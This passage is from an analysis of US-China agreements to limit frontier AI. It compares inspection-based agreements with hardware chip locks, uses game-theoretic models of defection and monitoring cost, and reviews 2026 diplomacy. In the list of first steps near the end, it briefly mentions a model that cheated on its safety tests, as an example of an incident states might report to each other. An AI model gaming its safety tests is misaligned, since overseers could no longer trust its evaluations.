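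The 10 percent figure is also uncertain. It is based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median estimate for the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5 percent or more. Aarne and Petrie doubled this to estimate the risk of a race without any coordination, including the risk of war. But stability depends on the risk each government believes in, and a government that believes it is 1 percent will defect at a 0.67 chance of winning, instead of the 0.74 needed when it believes the risk is 10 percent.

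### A rival that is still locked

Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one whose rules the chips enforce, even though locks make an agreement harder to break. Their argument concerns the position of the state injured by a breach.

Under inspection alone, both states own unrestricted chips. If A starts a forbidden run and inspectors report it, B can start its own the same day, so A's chance of winning stays close to one half. Under an agreement with locks, A may work on a bypass in secret for years. When B finds out, B's chips still enforce the rules, so B has to find its own bypass or get permission to change the rules. If rule changes need A's signature, A can refuse.

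Suppose A has a 60 percent chance of winning if it breaches an agreement that relies on inspectors, and an 80 percent chance if it secretly bypasses the locks in an agreement that relies on them. With the earlier values, defecting is worth 0.81 in the first case and 1.08 in the second, so A would keep the first agreement but break the second.

This comparison assumes that A has already found a bypass. A state that is still looking for one may fail, and inspectors may catch it tampering with its chips. If a failed attempt always leads to an open race at even odds, failure is worth 1.35 × 0.5, or about 0.68. A would then need to be more than 80 percent sure of success before an attempt was worthwhile. If nobody noticed failed attempts, A would lose nothing by trying. Locks therefore add most to an agreement when inspectors can also check them for tampering, and they may do harm if governments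 treat them as a reason to end inspections.

The danger is greatest if A finds a software flaw that frees all its chips at once. Aarne and Petrie think the mere possibility of such a flaw could lead states to reject binding rules.

Aarne and Petrie describe one situation in which locks would be the more stable choice. If a state could win or cause catastrophic damage within a few hours of breaking the rules, B could not respond in time, however fast the inspectors were. They did not find this plausible in 2025. Training a frontier model still takes much longer than a few hours, but a state could start using an existing model in a forbidden way within minutes. The argument for locks may therefore be stronger for rules about use than for rules about training.

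### A sudden race

Under inspection alone, the unrestricted chips that let B respond at once also let both states race at full speed as soon as the agreement fails. Each may have large datacenters that it can immediately switch to the dangerous methods it had avoided. With locks, an agreement is more likely to fail gradually, because both states have to make new chips or unlock the ones they have.

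*AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, recommends an agreement between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the scenario's writers, argues that a breakdown of the deal is a bigger and more neglected danger than a secret project. The post calls compute that accumulates during a pause "dry tinder" because it can make a later race faster. It still favors letting compute grow while states cooperate, provided they prepare beforehand for "mutually assured compute destruction" if the deal breaks down.

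In Aarne and Petrie's formula, a more dangerous race makes an agreement more stable, because defecting becomes less attractive. If the risk of catastrophe after a collapse is 30 percent instead of 10, the defector's chance of winning can rise to 0.95 before a breach becomes worthwhile. But agreements also fail through accidents, false alarms and bad judgment. Suppose an agreement based on inspection has a 10 percent chance of collapsing and a 30 percent risk of catastrophe if it does, while one with locks has a 20 percent chance of collapsing and a 10 percent risk. The first is more stable, but its overall risk of catastrophe is 3 percent, compared with 2 percent for the second. Nobody knows the real numbers, so the greater stability of inspection does not show which arrangement is safer.

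### What the model leaves out

The model gives losing the race the same value as a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. A government would usually rather be dominated by a rival than see its population destroyed. If losing is worth 0.5, a defector has less to fear, and the limit on its chance of winning falls from 0.74 to 0.61. If winning is also worth 2 instead of 1.5, the limit is 0.41, and the two states would rather race.

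The condition also assumes that a state which keeps its promise can count on receiving 1, but that state may fear that the other side will defect first. Under inspection, where the first defector has a 60 percent chance of winning, the victim's expected value is 1.35 × 0.4 = 0.54. A does better to stay in the agreement unless it thinks there is more than a 41 percent chance that B is about to break it. If going first raises the chance of winning to 70 percent, the agreement still meets the condition, but A does better to defect if it thinks the chance that B is about to do so is above 9 percent. Reducing the advantage of going first therefore makes states less likely to defect out of fear of the other side, as well as for gain.

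A large lead could also make the race safer for the leader, which might slow down and test its AI systems more carefully. A state with a secret bypass would then face a lower risk of catastrophe as well as a better chance of winning. The model treats that risk and the chance of winning as independent, so it understates the temptation to cheat.

Finally, in the model, any breach that the other side discovers ends the agreement. Real violations range from refusing an inspection or privately researching how to bypass a lock to building a secret datacenter, and states can sometimes recover from the smaller ones. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a violator could accept more intrusive inspections for a time, although one secret datacenter would make everyone wonder whether there were others.

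### Warning time during a pause

The advantage of going first can change while an agreement is in force, even if both sides obey it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which a leader and a follower stop improving their AI but keep adding compute. The follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

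If the follower secretly resumes work on the first day of the pause, the leader has 12 months to notice and respond. A secret program that starts later has more compute and catches up in less time, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. If it grows more slowly, the warning time also shrinks more slowly.

Gan then asks how much monitoring it takes to deter the follower. In the example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race 1.0, while a successful secret advance is worth 3.2 to the country that makes it. Monitoring deters the follower if the chance of catching it in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 percent. As the available time shrinks, monitoring must be more intensive, and so more expensive, to keep that chance the same. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead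 of racing, so it will pay at most 1.5 for monitoring.

| Months since the pause began | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Gain from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

If the follower needs 6.9 months to catch up, the cost of monitoring in Gan's agreement exceeds the gain from cooperation after 18.9 months. The pause in *AI 2040* is meant to last five years. If monitoring costs half as much, Gan's agreement can last until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start. At the original cost, a commitment to equal safety research on both sides would extend the agreement to month 25.5 by making cooperation more valuable. The follower catches up sooner when the two countries are more alike. If it has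 as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, which is too little time for an agreement at the original cost of monitoring.

These dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration. Gan also counts the leader as having lost once the follower overtakes it during the pause, although in the same simulation the leader later restarts and reaches the most advanced AI first. Deterrence here means only that cheating brings no gain on average. A follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Each country would lose about 5.2 by reducing that to 10 percent at the start of the pause, more than three times its gain from the agreement.

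Gan's model also suggests that a more dangerous race does not always make an agreement more stable. Aarne and Petrie assume that a state will join the race if the other breaks the agreement. But in Gan's scenario where a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than race, so the follower can break the agreement without fearing a response. The leader's threat to race becomes believable only after about six months, when safety research has made a race less dangerous.

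Locks would affect Gan's clock in two ways. If every new chip has a lock that holds, a secret program can use only old, unlocked chips. Its compute stops growing, so the warning time stops shrinking. But a leader whose own chips are locked cannot respond until someone unlocks them. In Gan's example, a one-month delay moves the last workable date from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9. If the delay is more than about five months, the agreement fails from the start, because the follower needs only 12 months to catch up and deterrence requires 6.9 of them.

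An unlock that takes 12 months after a notice of withdrawal would be far too slow for a state whose rival has cheated. That state would need a separate emergency release that neutral witnesses could approve without the rival's signature. But if the witnesses were wrong about the cheating, they would unlock one state's chips and let it race against a rival that had kept its promise.

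## Whether governments would accept automatic limits

Even if engineers built a secure lock for AI chips and diplomats found neutral witnesses to release it in an emergency, a government could still refuse to install it. An agreement can require four things of a state: admitting inspectors, getting other governments' consent before acting, giving others the power to stop it, or letting a machine stop it without anyone deciding at the time. Most devices combine several of these. An expiring license, for example, lets the issuer stop a state's chips, but the chips also stop automatically if the issuer fails to renew the license.

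### Four demands on a state

States have accepted inspection many times. International inspectors check nuclear material in most of the world's countries. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a search of another member's sites at short notice, though nobody used this right in the convention's first 25 years. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, treat nuclear inspection as a model for AI but point out two differences. Inspectors can tell from enriched uranium what a plant has been doing, while computations leave no physical traces. Nuclear inspectors can also time their visits by how long a country would need to make material for one bomb, but nobody can make a similar estimate for a new AI capability.

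Governments can find inspection harder to accept than the limits themselves. The Soviet Union agreed to limits on its missiles in 1972 but did not let American inspectors into its missile bases until the late 1980s. A secretive government may therefore prefer a lock that checks compliance inside the chip and sends no data out.

When governments have accepted that they need other states' consent to act, those states have mostly been allies or suppliers. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies kept a common list of goods that they would not sell to the Soviet bloc, and a member that wanted an exception needed the agreement of all the others. Countries that buy American nuclear fuel generally need Washington's permission to reprocess it. They accept this because they want the fuel, but no device prevents them from reprocessing it without permission.

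States often give others the power to stop them as a side effect of doing something useful. Russia kept about half of its central bank's reserves in foreign currencies and institutions, and Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of them in 2022. Over the next three years, central banks around the world bought gold about twice as fast as in the decade before. States might likewise accept dependence on foreign chip licenses until somebody used it against one of them.

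There is no clear precedent for a machine that stops a state without anyone deciding to do so. Patell and Guest offer the sanctions snapback in the Iran agreement as a partial precedent, but a government had to trigger it. Domestic law does contain automatic limits. In 2011 the US Congress passed spending cuts that would take effect automatically if its members failed to agree on a budget plan. The cuts began in 2013, and Congress then loosened the spending limits four times. Officials had to carry out the cuts and Congress could change the rule, unlike with a chip lock that needed neither officials nor later consent.

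### What governments said in late 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at the White House on September 24, 2026. Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026). China's official account, cited in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), reports that Xi said the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse.

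China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called on developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control. It also called for respect for national sovereignty, said all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and opposed unilateral coercive measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology. A license that Washington alone could withhold from Chinese chips would clearly violate these principles. A key that both governments held might be compatible with them, although Beijing could still see it as foreign interference.

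The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, around a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi called on both countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump told the summit on November 19 that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Earlier that month, Reuters had quoted Trump as not minding guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. A promise between the two governments might meet that condition, but a compulsory lock on every American AI chip looks much more like the regulation that Trump opposes.

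US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that Trump and Xi had agreed at their meeting that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how this would work.

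American policy was moving toward tighter one-sided controls. Days before Trump's speech, the United States moved to restrict several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). These limits give Beijing a reason to distrust any plan to keep its chips abroad as a deposit, because such a plan depends on remote access.

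Britain wants a broader agreement. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on November 30, sets out a "Manchester Compact" that Britain will pursue as president of the G20 next year. It has four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
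- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The compact would therefore involve mild inspection of companies. The announcement does not propose that governments get each other's consent for training runs or hold keys to each other's chips. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

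### Whose human control?

An expiring license seems to fit the principle of human control well. If a person has to approve each renewal, AI runs only as long as somebody wants it to. The lock does not need to contain any AI, since it only carries out a rule that people agreed on beforehand.

The difficulty is deciding which people should have control. If Washington and Beijing must both sign, Chinese chips remain under human control, but Americans share that control. Chinese officials presumably mean something else by "human control". Britain's first guardrail doesn't specify who would "step in", so they could work for the developer, its government or a group of states.

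Automatic enforcement fits the principle less well if software has to determine what a chip is doing. If an AI system blocked computations that looked like forbidden training, an error could stop a state's datacenters without any person having reviewed the decision. A fixed limit on operations avoids this problem but is easier to evade.

Military use creates a second conflict. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes Bessent as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". A lock that automatically switched off a country's air defense software during a crisis could do as much damage as an attack, without anyone having ordered it. A sensible division would let a simple rule block new training runs automatically but require named officials to decide before anything already in use is switched off. A violator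 could also use the time those officials need to decide.

The Shenzhen understanding could use such hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states might fit military drones with chips that prove a human has to approve certain actions. Designers would have to turn "human involvement" into a rule that a chip can check, without revealing how the weapon works. They would also have to stop an army from swapping in an ordinary chip when war begins. Aarne and Petrie consider binding versions quite speculative.

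Patell and Guest discuss a related idea called active shields, weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. Both sides would have reason to deceive the sensors that detect an attack, the owner to unlock its weapons and the enemy to keep them locked. A weapon that works only inside a set area needs a simpler check, because it only has to detect its own location. Even so, such weapons would reassure a rival only if they made up a large part of the arsenal.

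### Who would gain and who would lose

Aarne and Petrie also apply their model of defection to the decision to join an agreement. With the same values as before (1.5 for winning and a 10 percent risk of catastrophe), a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning values the race at

1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08.

One state values the race at slightly more than the 1 it would get from the agreement, so it refuses to sign. Its rival has a 20 percent chance of winning and values the race at only 0.27, so it would sign.

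The leader would change its mind if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 percent. The rival could also offer concessions, perhaps on trade, that made the agreement worth more than 1.08 to the leader. The rival could concede a lot before racing became the better choice for it. The hard part may be finding a concession that the leader values and believes will last.

| State | What it gives up | What it gains | What it would probably demand |
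|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI state | A good chance of winning the race | Less risk of catastrophe or attack | Reliable proof that rivals comply, and concessions |
| Trailing power | Secrecy and some freedom to catch up | A veto over the leader's most dangerous projects | A key of its own and access to the leader's models |
| Supplier of chips or chipmaking machines | Sales of unlocked products | More influence over the rules | A key or compensation |
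| Importer without a key | Free use of the chips it buys | Protection from other countries' AI accidents | A share in a key and guaranteed basic computing |

A cap on training has a drawback for a trailing power, because the leader keeps the better models it already has and the cap may stop others from training equally good ones. Aarne and Petrie describe how the leader could share such a model by installing it on the other state's locked chips, where that state could use it privately but could not copy the weights. The trailing power would have a lasting benefit because the leader could not later take the model back, but the leader would have to trust the chips to resist tampering by the other state's laboratories.

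Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which supply the industry, could refuse to supply factories that make unlocked chips. They might want a key in return. Giving Taiwan a key would be especially difficult, because Beijing does not recognize Taiwan as a state.

Most countries would buy chips that enforce rules they had no part in writing. Ansari expects importing states to resist this because a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, would be in control. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for such an unequal bargain. Most of its members gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, while five kept their arsenals and promised to negotiate disarmament and share civilian nuclear technology. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse suggest a similar trade for AI, in which states that do not develop frontier models would get subsidized access to them.

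Aarne and Petrie would let smaller states share one key as a group, and the group would need voting rules. Suppose 40 countries share a key and 27 must agree before the group signs. Any 14 of them can then withhold the signature. If new rules need every approver's signature, those 14 can block them for the whole world. A major power that wanted to block a rule without using its own veto would need to persuade or bribe only 14 countries.

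### The case for acceptance

A government may accept limits because it fears the alternative more. Aarne and Petrie do not expect anything like their proposal to happen unless major governments come to believe AI is as dangerous as nuclear technology. They argue that governments that believed this would control chips anyway. The choice would then be between a system whose rules several states have approved and national controls that each state imposes on others.

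Fear of war could persuade a leader to sign the agreement even if it has little fear of AI itself. If the leader with an 80 percent chance of winning sees only a 5 percent risk that AI causes a catastrophe, racing is worth 1.14 to it, so it refuses. If it also sees a separate 15 percent risk that its rival will start a disastrous war to stop it from winning, the value of racing drops to 0.97, and it does better to sign.

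Patell and Guest likewise argue that restraint would serve the United States, because even a war it won would do it great harm. They note that during the Cold War the country sometimes arranged its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable instead of maximizing its ability to win. This is evidence that a great power can choose restraint, though the US government kept full control of those forces and could have reversed its choice.

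Governments may also be reluctant because they doubt that rivals would limit themselves too. When an interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance in 2025 whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, partly because China might not pause. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse take his answer as a sign that better proof of compliance could make an agreement possible. Such proof could remove this objection, but Vance's answer does not show that it was the only one.

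### The case for refusal

In February 2026, Patell and Guest considered it "very unlikely" that the United States would at the time give up its sovereignty in the way their speculative devices require, and they doubted that it should. These devices include chips held abroad as a deposit and penalties that trigger automatically. Trump's speech in Shenzhen gives no reason to think the odds have improved since. Patell and Guest think the United States would have to see much more value in restraint than it does now to accept such devices.

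The ability to make binding promises also creates a problem, because once a state can bind itself, its rivals can press it to do so on other matters. For instance, a government that cannot make a binding promise to abandon an ally has some protection from demands that it do so, but it would lose that protection if it had a lock that rivals could adjust.

Armed forces would probably object most strongly, since they might lose AI systems when they were most needed. Exempting them would make an agreement easier to sign but would leave each side unsure what the other's military datacenters were doing. Aarne and Petrie suggest that such a center could be cut off from outside networks and release only short, verifiable statements that it had followed the rules. This would let a rival check compliance but not stop the center, so it could reassure the rival only while the statements continued.

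An agreement would also have to cover companies. Patell and Guest cite research indicating that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's successes as an extension of American state power. A promise by the Pentagon alone would therefore do little to reassure Beijing. But an agreement will face more domestic opponents if it restricts more private datacenters.

In the United States, a formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48, even though the treaty would not have given any foreign government control over American weapons. A treaty that gave China a key to American datacenters would be far harder to defend. Chinese leaders do not face such a vote, but the accusations over Nvidia's H20 would make it awkward for them to accept a lock to which the United States held the key.

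Even allies may not trust each other with such powers. In March 2025 the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week while pressing it to negotiate with Russia. European politicians then asked whether Washington could also disable the F-35 fighter jets it had sold to their countries. The Pentagon's program office replied that the aircraft had no kill switch, but their owners still depend on American software updates and spare parts. Requiring several countries to agree on a shutdown might ease these fears, but as Ansari argues, better engineering alone cannot settle these objections.

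### What states could try first

Governments could start with steps that cost little and are easy to reverse. Aarne and Petrie describe several possibilities, which could follow one another roughly in this order:

1. Two states run agreed safety tests of their finished models on a small number of chips that both trust. This needs far fewer special chips than monitoring the training.
2. Some civilian datacenters issue proofs about their training runs, such as how much compute they used. There is no treaty, and either side can stop at any time.
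3. The states use the same kind of proof to warn each other of incidents, for example a model that cheated on its safety tests. Without proof, a rival might take the warning for a trick to slow it down.
4. Each state locks a few civilian datacenters to an agreed rule for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days. The restriction then ends by itself.
5. The locked datacenters also keep the weights of their most powerful models from moving to chips without a lock.
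6. The states require joint signatures for the largest new training runs.

This order does not match the severity of the four demands. A government might accept the 30-day commitment well before it accepted a need for foreign signatures, because it would choose the datacenters and dates itself and no rival would hold a key. It might do so even though the commitment sounds like the most extreme demand, since a machine would stop forbidden work without anyone deciding to stop it.

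The possible loss would also be small. If the locked datacenters held 5 percent of a state's compute and a fault stopped them for the full 30 days, the state would lose about 0.4 percent of its computing for the year. Hospitals and other essential services could run on different chips.

Such a trial commitment would do little to prevent cheating, because a state could move its forbidden work to unlocked chips. It would be more useful as a test of the lock. Each government could let its own laboratories attack some of the chips, count how often the lock blocked permitted work, and see whether the other side renewed its commitment on time. If the locks failed, both governments would find out before applying them to their largest datacenters or any military systems.
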